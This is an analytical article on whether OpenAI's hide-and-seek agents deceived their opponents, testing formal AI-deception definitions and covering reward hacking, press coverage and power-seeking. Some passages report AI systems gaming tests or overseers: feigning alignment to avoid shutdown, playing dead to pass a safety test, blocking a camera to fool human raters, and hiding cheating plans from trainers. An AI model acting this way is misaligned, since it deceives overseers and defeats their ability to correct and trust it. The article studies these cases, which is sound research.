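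Broad and narrow accounts both count the decoy in case C as deception, provided that the hider built it on purpose. They disagree about case A, where the hider leaves no trace and the seeker has no idea which room to try. Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception, while Mahon and Carson would call it keeping the seeker ignorant. The sealed shelter in case B doesn't keep the seeker from knowing where the hiders are. It is deception only if preventing a true belief is enough and beliefs about which corner a hider is standing in count, or if deception needn't involve beliefs and includes anything that blocks a view.

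## The strategies judged by definitions of deception written for AI

Researchers who study AI need a definition of deception that they can apply to a program without first deciding whether the program has beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent of which gave no formal definition. Existing definitions differ, much as philosophers' definitions do, on whether keeping someone ignorant is enough to count as deception. But several are precise enough to test on each of the hiders' strategies.

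### What the other player would do if it knew

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, look only at how one player's behaviour affects another's. They take a game at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own play. They compare it with an imaginary version in which one player, the target, directly observes some fact. The other player has an incentive to deceive the target about that fact if three things hold:

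1. It influences the target's decision, so the target would have decided differently if it had played worse.
2. This influence disappears in the imaginary version, so it must have worked only through what the target knew about the fact.
3. The target decides differently in the two versions.

In their main example, a human can shut down an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not. The system gains 10 points for staying on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 point for acting on its own preferences and loses 1 for acting against them. An unaligned system that helps people and stays on ends with 9 points, while one that acts on its preferences and gets shut down ends with −9. Both kinds of system therefore help, and the human leaves both on. A human who could tell them apart would shut down the unaligned one.

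This definition also covers withholding information, even when the withholder doesn't know it. In another example, an AI system in a nuclear command post, whose goal is to prevent a launch, can hold back an intelligence report it hasn't read. If the human wouldn't launch without the report, the system holds it back, and Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive. The human may lack the report but still have judged the odds of an attack correctly.

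The same reasoning applies to hiding places. Suppose the program puts a hider in one of two rooms at random, and the hider can close its door so that the rooms look alike from the corridor. A seeker that can open either door has to guess, while a seeker that knew which room the hider was in would go there every time. Closing the door meets all three conditions, so plain concealment counts as deception here.

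Now suppose the hider locks the door. A seeker that knows the right room still has no reason to go there, because it can't open the door. The lock changes what the seeker does even when the seeker knows everything, so the second condition fails. OpenAI's sealed shelter is like the locked room, so on this definition it isn't deception about where the hiders are.

The definition fits the experiment only loosely, because it assumes that play has settled into an equilibrium, while the hide-and-seek agents kept changing their strategies. Ward and colleagues also call the generality of their definition both a strength and a weakness. Passing such a broad test gives a high level of assurance about a system, but the test doesn't separate deliberate deception from side effects. They proposed adding intention in later work.

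### Regular false beliefs

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. It only has to behave regularly in ways that tend to give others false beliefs, when doing so makes sense as a means to something else, such as winning a game.

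The hiders meet most of this definition, since they build shelters regularly and do it for points, but they don't create a false belief in the seekers. Two of the survey's own game examples show the difference. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to send forces to an area it wasn't going to attack. Pluribus, a poker program, made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding. Opponents saw what usually signals an attack or a strong hand when there was neither. A ring of locked boxes gives the seekers no such false signal.

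The definition doesn't mention omission, so leaving a seeker with no idea where to look wouldn't count as deception unless it also led the seeker to believe something false. As a practical test, Park and colleagues also ask whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. Few people would call a child deceptive for building a fort out of sofa cushions and sitting in it.

### The sealed shelter, condition by condition

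Ward, Toni and Belardinelli published a stricter definition with Tom Everitt in 2023, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and this one does require intention. As Starace and colleagues restate it, one agent deceives another about a proposition if

1. the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision or action,
2. the second agent believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. the first agent does not believe the proposition.

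"Believes" and "intentionally" have behavioural meanings here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is the reason for its policy. The test for this is whether some other policy would have been just as good if the outcome had been guaranteed.

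When two hiders are inside a finished shelter of boxes and a seeker is outside, the hiders have deceived the seeker only if it believes something false. The obvious candidate is that nobody is inside. Seekers that have learned to use ramps drag one to the shelter and climb in, which we wouldn't expect if they had observed the shelter to be empty, so they don't seem to believe that it is.

For the 75 million episodes before the seekers learned to use ramps, they could do nothing about a closed ring, whether or not hiders were inside. Starace and colleagues note that if an agent acts the same whether a proposition is true or false, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it believes the proposition. The seekers' play during that period therefore gave no evidence of whether they believed hiders were inside the ring.

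The seeker might instead hold a narrower false belief, such as that the hiders are in the left-hand corner of the shelter when they are in the right-hand one. To count as believing this, the seeker would have to act on it, for instance by dropping in on the left. Baker and colleagues report no such pattern, and the hiders do nothing to suggest the wrong corner. A seeker that doesn't know which corner the hiders are in is ignorant, and the 2023 definition distinguishes ignorance from false belief.

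Nobody has reported testing this directly, but an experimenter could do so by switching off the mask that removes hidden hiders from the seeker's observations. If the seeker still took the same ramp to the same wall, it would have had no relevant false belief to correct.

The hiders meet the third condition. They observe their own positions, and on this definition an agent can't hold a false belief about something it directly observes, so they don't believe the ring is empty.

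The hiders probably meet the first condition, which requires intention. Suppose that hiders who don't build a shelter are in view for 60 of the 144 scored steps. They score 144 − 2 × 60 = +24, while hiders in a shelter score +144. If the seekers were guaranteed to stay outside and see no one, whatever the hiders did, hiders who didn't build would also score +144, and the shelter would give no advantage. By the definition's test, this means the hiders intend to keep the seekers outside and unable to see them.

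The test gives a different result for a false belief. In this case, the seekers are guaranteed only to believe that the hiders are somewhere else, and the hiders stand in the open. The seekers set off in the wrong direction but happen to have a hider in view for, say, 20 steps on the way. The hiders end on +104, and building a shelter would still have raised their score, so a false belief isn't the reason they build it.

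The test uses only the scores, so it gives an answer even if a trained network never chooses between policies and training just makes rewarded actions more likely. Starace and colleagues instead assess intent at the level of design, by asking whether someone structured an algorithm to cause a particular outcome. Their approach leads to the same conclusion, because OpenAI built the reward around staying out of sight.

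The shelter therefore meets the first and third conditions but not the second. An empty ring that hiders built to draw seekers away could meet all three. The seekers would act as though the hiders were inside it, the hiders would know they weren't, and the hiders wouldn't need the ring if the seekers were certain to go to the wrong place anyway. Deception under this definition is possible in the game, but the hiders' reported strategies don't include it.

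### Concealment and omission since 2025

Newer definitions tend to mention concealment or omission explicitly, partly because language models can mislead people without stating anything false. Starace and colleagues describe a deceptive character in a role-playing game who relied on misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8 per cent of cases. The hiders' inability to send messages therefore doesn't rule out deception.

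Most of these definitions count concealment as deception only when it is a means of producing a false belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to "conceal or fabricate" facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, doesn't require a deliberate attempt, only that an agent cause such a belief in a goal-directed way, which it can do by leaving something out. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of someone who hides the last chocolate bar in his room so that another person thinks there is none left.

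*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact it withheld, the fact matters, and the response leaves the user with a false understanding. It doesn't count an open refusal as deception. A closed shelter resembles an open refusal. The hiders know where they are, and their location matters to the seekers, but a seeker that finds a wall of locked boxes isn't left thinking it has seen everything.

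*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) has the broadest wording. It lists omission alongside fabrication and misleading framing, and describes omission as "failing to provide relevant true information". These categories are meant for what language models tell people. Read literally, the description of omission would cover all hiding, and applying the categories to opponents in a game who can't communicate would leave little that isn't deception.

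*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, is more useful here because it covers actions as well as words. It borrows from the study of animal signals and sets aside intention. A signal is deceptive if three things are true:

- The receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the signaller's own.
- The receiver acts rationally on that belief.
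- The action benefits the signaller, or could.

The survey also includes "strategic silence" as a possible form of deception. If the ring of boxes is the signal, the seeker's belief that the hiders are inside matches what the hiders know, so the first condition isn't met. A hider that leaves no sign of where it went is harder to classify, because the survey doesn't specify whether a seeker with no belief about the hider's location counts as a mismatch.

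The survey separates deception from errors that happen to bring reward by looking for behaviour that recurs, becomes more likely the more reward it brings, and works by changing the receiver's belief and then its action. Shelter-building clearly recurs and brings reward. But if the program gave the seekers every hider's exact coordinates and kept scoring by sight, hiders in a shelter that the seekers couldn't enter would still finish on +144, so the result doesn't depend on what the seekers believe.

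*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws a related distinction between systems that happen to produce false beliefs and systems that select a behaviour because it misleads. Hide-and-seek training could have favoured misleading behaviour, since a misled seeker might look in the wrong direction, but the hiders earned the reward by building a shelter, without misleading the seekers.

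### Blocking sight and blocking access

A shelter blocks the seekers' view of the hiders and also keeps the seekers out. If its walls were glass, the seekers still couldn't get in, but one could stand outside and watch the hiders for the whole game, leaving them with a score of −144. Curtains would hide them only until a seeker walked through. Only the opacity of the walls has to do with concealment, and much of what the hiders learned concerns keeping the seekers out.

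The coordinate test also separates the two for the other strategies. If a strategy works just as well against seekers that know where everybody is, it doesn't depend on keeping them ignorant or misleading them.

| Strategy | Blocks sight | Blocks access | Against seekers that know where everyone is | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeing behind a wall | Yes, until a seeker comes round it | No | Works less well, since seekers can go straight to the hider | Only if keeping a seeker ignorant is enough, or if it regularly leaves seekers with a false belief |
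| Building a shelter | Yes | Yes | Works as before while seekers can't get in | No, if deception requires a false belief. It hides the hiders from view but not the place they are in |
| Locking ramps | No | Yes | Works as before | No. It removes a means of climbing and hides nothing |
| Box surfing | No, it gains the seekers a view | No, it gains them access | Doesn't apply, as this is the seekers' own strategy | No. It exploits the movement rules and misleads nobody |
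| Locking spare boxes | No | Yes | Works as before | No. It removes the seekers' vehicle and hides nothing |

The crudest strategy, running behind a wall and continuing to run, comes closest to deception. It may leave a seeker heading for a place the hider has already left. If seekers act on the last position they saw, they accept something false, and if this happens regularly, Park and colleagues' definition might apply. The 2023 definition also requires the hider to keep running in order to send the seeker to the wrong place, rather than just to get away. Nobody has tested whether seekers act on the last position they saw or why hiders keep running. As the hiders improved, they relied less on what the seekers knew and more on what the seekers could physically do.

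Locking a ramp stops the seekers from moving it to the shelter but doesn't hide it. The ramp stands at the edge of the arena, where a seeker can still see it and climb it. Locking ramps looks more cunning than running away because the hiders deal with a threat before it arises. Locking the spare boxes works the same way, although the boxes in the shelter wall are locked too and do block the view.

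Box surfing surprised the game's designers, but that doesn't make it deception. The Peking University survey extends deception to some cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to score highly. In these cases, the receiver is the reward function or evaluation system. The survey's example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Even this extended sense doesn't fit box surfing well, because the score depends on whether a seeker sees a hider, and a surfing seeker that drops into a shelter does see one.

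### Whether the episode matters to research on deception

One can accept all these verdicts and still think that people who worry about deceptive AI should care about the hiders. The argument that follows is not the stated position of any of these works.

The hiders earned reward for not being observed, and they learned to change what their observers could observe. Without being told to use boxes, they built a barrier from them while the seekers were still frozen. When the seekers found a way past the barrier, the hiders learned to block that too. A language model that hides something may be repeating a pattern from the stories and arguments it learned from, but the hiders had no human writing to imitate and learned their strategies from the reward alone.

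If trainers penalize only the bad behaviour they see, a system can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by staying out of view. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* claims that hiding objectives or capabilities can earn higher rewards under many training regimes. It also warns that monitoring can encourage new forms of deception aimed at the monitors, and it has a category for systems that manipulate their surroundings to evade oversight. Hide-and-seek would then be a small, easily observed case of the same incentive.

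The reply is that the rules openly assign one team to hide and give it a preparation phase to do so. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes box surfing and the other exploits as unwanted, and calls for ways to build environments that don't produce them. Ordinary shelters aren't among those exploits, because the hiders who built them were doing their assigned task.

The seeker is also an opponent, not a supervisor. The nearest thing to a supervisor is the training program, which calculated the reward and gave the critic the position of everything in the arena. No hider gained a point by hiding from that program. Park and colleagues cite a case much closer to deceiving a supervisor, in which AI agents learned to play dead to avoid a safety test meant to eliminate the variants that replicated fastest. In that case, unlike in hide-and-seek, the observer was the researchers'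 own test, and the behavior it recorded was misleading.

Starace and colleagues don't discuss this game, but they give another reason for caution. They propose grading research on deceptive algorithms by the harm it could enable. They put two programs at the lowest level, one for liar's poker, a bluffing game, and one for hidden-role games. These programs rely on their game's fixed rules and limited moves, and can't deceive anyone outside it. A policy for dragging simulated boxes into a ring is at least as tied to its setting, since the hiders' skills transferred poorly even to other tasks in the same simulator.

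These replies are convincing about deception but weaker on the narrower point about observation, because reinforcement learning treats a penalty for being seen by an opponent the same as a penalty for being seen by an overseer. If designers scored a robot by what a camera recorded, and putting a box in front of the lens raised the score, training would favour doing so. The overseer would then lose sight of the robot without anyone believing anything false. The robot might not find this solution, though, since it would first have to block the lens by accident, probably more than once.

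## How the episode has been received and cited since 2019

OpenAI presented hide-and-seek as research on training capable agents, and its September 2019 announcement doesn't mention deception. OpenAI suggested that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". It also expected competition to scale better than rewards for novelty as a way to produce human-relevant skills. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, as a poster for its 2020 meeting.

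"Human-relevant" here means behaviour that people recognize and might find useful, such as building a shelter or climbing a ramp. The evidence was that hiders built shelters, while agents rewarded for novelty moved objects around with no obvious purpose. OpenAI acknowledged that it had made this comparison by watching the agents, which would be harder in larger worlds, so it proposed the five tests outside the game as a numerical measure. Those tests found only slight advantages, in three of the five tasks, and were therefore weaker evidence for the claim than the observed behaviour.

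*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also makes more cautious claims than the announcement. It calls the results a proof of concept and says that the game allows a limited range of strategies, so agents probably won't progress beyond the six phases without changes to the game.

### The first press reports

In *Hide_and_seek*, a short post on his website, Baker (2019) listed coverage in the Financial Times, Vox, MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, New Scientist and several other outlets. Reports that overstated the work often did so when explaining why it mattered.

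Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* describes a game that leads agents to develop humanlike behaviours, which increase their intelligence and improve their later performance. Tests outside the game had mixed results, which don't support this claim.

Baker's comments to Synced were more conditional. He compared the game to evolution, in which competition among organisms eventually produced humans, whom he called "the AGI of the natural world in a sense" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a single system that can do many kinds of task). He said that if a process like this could scale up to a much more complex environment, the agents might become able to solve real tasks for people. The experiment didn't test whether the process could scale up in this way.

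VentureBeat reported that the researchers asserted their work might support systems that diagnose illnesses, predict protein structures and pick out structures in CT scans. This claim does not appear in the main text of the paper. The article then quotes an earlier interview with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a rival laboratory, about that company's game-playing programs. DeepMind was working on medical scans and protein structures at the time, so the examples may have come from its work.

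Technical readers made mistakes too. VITAlab's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019), a summary the research group posted a day after publication, lists among its highlights that the learned strategies "transfer well to new problems". OpenAI called the transfer results mixed, so the summary presents one of the experiment's main weaknesses as a strength. The article on the World Economic Forum site makes a harmless mistake in calling the game's environment Polyworld, which is a separate artificial-life system from 1994 that the paper mentions.

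### What other researchers made of it

Outside researchers gave Quanta Magazine differing opinions. Danny Lange, a vice president at the video game company Unity Technologies, was impressed by how quickly the agents had learned to use tools and wondered whether agents with more tools would invent a ladder. He saw nothing to stop tool use from becoming increasingly complex.

Wojciech Jaśkowski of Nnaisense, a Swiss AI company, was "rather skeptical" about the experiment's usefulness. He thought it was nice to know that this was possible, but he wasn't surprised after AI's successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he saw no groundbreaking methods. OpenAI Five had beaten a professional Dota 2 team in April 2019, and by October DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human StarCraft II players.

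Jaśkowski was right about the methods. OpenAI says it used the same algorithms and training infrastructure as for OpenAI Five and for Dactyl, its robotic hand, and the paper's abstract refers to "standard reinforcement learning algorithms at scale". The researchers were claiming that familiar methods could produce tool use when agents competed in a suitable environment, not that the learning method was new.

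Igor Mordatch, who had worked on the project at OpenAI before moving to Google Brain, defended the hide-and-seek environment. He found it hard to imagine an agent for Dota or Go solving real-world tasks, but he thought hide-and-seek was different because it gave the agents room to develop. Quanta also reported that the agents taught themselves to make their own tools.

This is a reasonable defence of studying physical games, but it overstates what the agents did. The designers supplied the boxes and ramps, and the agents learned to move, lock and combine them. The hide-and-seek agents' experience didn't help them much in other tasks either, even ones with the same objects and actions.

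Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits an agent to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Most of OpenAI's evidence suggests that its agents were fitted to a niche. They coped fairly well with larger versions of the game, but on new tasks their experience helped little or not at all.

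Baker told Quanta that the agents were very far from anything he would call intelligent or sentient. Mordatch said that their behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it wasn't clear their knowledge was organized in a humanlike way.

Joel Leibo, a computational neuroscientist at DeepMind, offered the most sympathetic outside view. He wondered whether the history of life might be a form of self-play, in which each innovation changes the conditions for everything else. His example was the tiny algae-like organisms that filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which allowed larger organisms to evolve. Leibo had a stake in the idea because he had co-written DeepMind's March 2019 paper on how competition and cooperation lead to innovation. OpenAI also thanked him for comments on its own paper.

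Baker similarly compared a newly learned skill to a beneficial mutation that puts pressure on other organisms. The comparison works for the arms race between the teams but less well for how they change, because hiders and seekers, unlike separate species, normally shared one policy, and every adjustment to it could affect both teams. The agents also had far less ability to change their world than Leibo's algae, since they could rearrange the boxes and ramps but couldn't add a new kind of object or action.

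### Broken physics and cheating bots

The most striking headlines were about physics. The Sociable's *AI breaks simulated laws of physics to win at hide and seek* drew on OpenAI's own message about broken physics. *Ready or Not* describes the agents as hacking the physics of the game world.

These descriptions confuse the laws of nature with the rules of the simulator. Box surfing would be impossible for a person on a crate, but it follows the simulator's rules exactly. The agents could not alter the program that calculated the results. The Sociable's claim that the AI broke the laws its developers had programmed is therefore wrong, because box surfing was possible only because of those laws.

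The hiders who pushed ramps through the outer wall come closer to fitting the headline, because they relied on an error in the simulation. But they only found positions where the program gave a result nobody wanted, and didn't change any of its rules.

Quanta makes the opposite mistake. Box surfing, the behaviour that surprised the researchers most, depended on a force that doesn't exist in the real world. Yet Quanta describes the simulator as preventing real-world impossibilities, such as walking through walls, and reports that the researchers saw the unexpected behaviours as proof of what their system could discover under real-world rules.

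The story also changed in retelling. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) appeared 16 months after the experiment but called it recent. It says the hiders responded to the ramps by bending the game's physics and throwing them out of the playing field. OpenAI did report getting rid of ramps as one of the exploits, but in the main game the hiders usually dragged the ramps to the edge and locked them. Hackaday's summary omits this usual strategy and describes the rarer, more spectacular one instead.

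Engadget says in its headline that the bots "cheat". Cheating normally means breaking a rule to gain an unfair advantage, but the hiders in Engadget's account block exits and take the ramp inside, both of which the game allowed.

### What a citation count can't show

A high citation count on an index such as Semantic Scholar wouldn't show that many researchers accept a particular reading of hide-and-seek. *SRL* used the game to test software for large training runs, and Shacklett and colleagues used it to measure a simulator's speed. Neither purpose requires a view on whether the agents are intelligent or deceptive.

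Citation counts also include later papers by members of the original team, such as Wu and Kanitscheider. These are weaker evidence of outside influence than papers by unconnected groups.

Citation counts understate the experiment's influence because some writers cite OpenAI's announcement or the Quanta article instead of the paper. The counts also treat a mention in a list of related work the same as a detailed analysis, and an accurate summary the same as a mistaken one.

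### Competition as a source of new tasks

Researchers who work on autocurricula come closest to using the game as its creators intended. Wu told Synced that academics needed good environments to study, and that this one was a little more complicated than the simple two-dimensional worlds then in use but far less so than StarCraft. Later papers on faster training have used it as a problem of that intermediate complexity, and the search simulator HASE adapted hide-and-seek in 2026.

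The experiment suits these uses well because it gives researchers a recognizable series of strategies to look for, and other teams have reproduced the first four.

The larger claim is that competition can keep producing new tasks without limit. VentureBeat quotes the paper, in which Baker and colleagues say they are confident that such environments could eventually lead agents to acquire "an unbounded number" of skills. The experiment produced six phases, and they doubted that the same game would produce a seventh. This supports the idea that competition can replace some of the work of designing tasks, but the designers still had to build a world with something left to discover. When they removed the random walls, the sequence stopped earlier.

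The training run was also too short to settle whether six phases was the limit. It ended about 40 million episodes after surf defence appeared, whereas the seekers had needed 270 million to get from ramp defence to box surfing. The authors' doubt about a seventh phase is therefore a judgement about the game rather than a finding from extended training.

DeepMind's XLand project took up the problem of generality in 2021. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes training agents on a huge range of generated games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, then testing them on games held back from training. It reports good performance on versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. This addresses Toussaint's concern more directly than OpenAI's experiment does, because the agents had to play hide-and-seek without having practised it. The held-out games still took place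 in the same family of worlds, with familiar kinds of objects, so the results don't show that the agents could handle unfamiliar problems in general.

### Box surfing as specification gaming

The view of box surfing as an unwanted exploit goes back to the experimenters. When Baker and colleagues discuss unwanted behaviours in their paper, they cite two well-known works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) discusses agents that earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects anecdotes about programs that evolved unexpected solutions.

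One anecdote in that collection resembles box surfing. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for reaching a target, expecting them to learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and reached the target by falling over. To prevent this, he made taller creatures start further away.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a list of specification-gaming examples. In one, a program rewarded for matching a target output learned to delete the file containing the target, and then got its reward for outputting nothing. Another standard case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the agent was supposed to race but scored more by repeatedly circling through three targets.

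The exploits in hide-and-seek differ in how well they match these cases:

| Case | What the designers wanted | What the agent did | Did the score measure what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finish the race | Circled through three targets | No |
| Deleted file | Match the target output | Removed the target | No |
| Running off with a box | Hide inside the play area | Left and kept going | No, until OpenAI added a penalty |
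| Pushing a ramp through a wall | Defend against ramps in a solid world | Got rid of the ramp | Yes, but the physics contained an error |
| Box surfing | Find the hiders | Rode a box over the wall | Yes, but the movement rules were unrealistic |

In the first three cases, the agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted. A surfing seeker does what it is rewarded for, which is seeing the hiders.

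A formal definition makes clear what the disagreement is about. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. One is the proxy, which the agent trains on, and the other is the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Let J be the average total that a policy earns. Reward hacking is possible if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

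J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The second policy earns more points but does worse by the designers' standard.

Suppose one seeker, π, waits outside a closed shelter and another, π′, surfs in. The first sees nobody and ends on −144. The second might see a hider for 90 of the 144 scored steps and end on 2 × 90 − 144 = +36. If the designers want only that the seeker sees hiders, the true reward is the same as the proxy, and surfing is better by both. If they also want behaviour that would be possible in the real world, and would rather have a seeker fail than succeed by impossible means, surfing is better by the proxy but worse by the true reward, which makes it reward hacking.

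OpenAI seems to have had mixed views of box surfing. The researchers wanted behaviour grounded in physics, which counts against it, but they also presented it as the fifth of six phases, and Baker told Quanta it was exciting when it happened. They handled other exploits differently, adding a penalty when hiders left the play area and trying to correct the physics when ramps went through walls.

Box surfing is therefore a fair example of agents exploiting something their designers overlooked, but not a good example of a badly written reward, because a more exact reward for seeing hiders wouldn't have prevented it. The designers would have had to change the movement rules or penalize grabbing a box while standing on it.

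The episode also illustrates how people discover such problems. Wu told Synced that "before it happens, you never know", and that the team found the ramp problem by watching what the trained policy did. This was practical because the arena was small and strange movements were easy to see.

### Power-seeking

General introductions to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have also cited hide-and-seek as a case of learning agents that gained more options by acquiring and protecting resources. The underlying idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as resources or control, because these help with almost any goal.

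Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists work by Baker and colleagues in its references. The report examines whether advanced AI systems might seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity. The listing alone doesn't show how much Carlsmith's argument depends on that work, and the case for that danger needs far more than hide-and-seek could provide.

Some behaviour in the experiment does fit the basic idea. Hiders earned no reward for controlling objects, but they learned to lock even boxes they had no use for, which took options away from the seekers.

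The games with food are better evidence than the standard game, because they changed the final goal and the hiders still learned to control where the seekers could go. This is a small example of different goals leading to similar means.

Several facts count against reading more into it. In all these games, the hiders lost when their opponents succeeded, so restricting the opponents was nearly the same as winning. The agents rewarded for novelty had no opponents and moved objects around without securing them. The hiders also ignored the food when it appeared over the widest area. An agent that always sought more resources would have tried to enclose it, though these hiders may have failed to discover how.

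*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish this version. In these theorems, power means roughly how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals, and the results concern ideal agents that always choose the best available policy.

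The hide-and-seek experiment supports the modest claim that training can produce control over resources without directly rewarding it, but not the claim that most goals would lead a capable system to seek power over people. The hiders learned their habits over millions of games, and nobody has shown that they would seek control in an unfamiliar setting.

### Deception

The works on AI deception whose definitions are relevant to the hiders tend to take their examples from other games, often using feints and bluffs that give an opponent a false belief.

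The hide-and-seek experiment recorded shelters that blocked the seekers' view and access, but it recorded no false beliefs. A writer who cites the shelters as evidence that AI taught itself to deceive would therefore need to say which broad sense of deception they mean.

In another OpenAI experiment, from 2017, researchers used human judgements of a simulated robot's behaviour to train it to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Like the hiders, it earned reward by exploiting what an observer could see from a particular position. But its observers were the people whose judgements trained it, and they mistook the pose for a successful grasp.

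Baker later worked on a case of hiding from an overseer. In 2025, he and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models, in the reasoning they produced before answering, sometimes wrote out plans to cheat on programming tests. When the researchers penalized those plans during training, many models kept cheating but stopped stating their intention openly. These models were concealing cheating from the trainers who were trying to stop it, whereas the hiders had only kept out of an opponent's sight, as the rules required.
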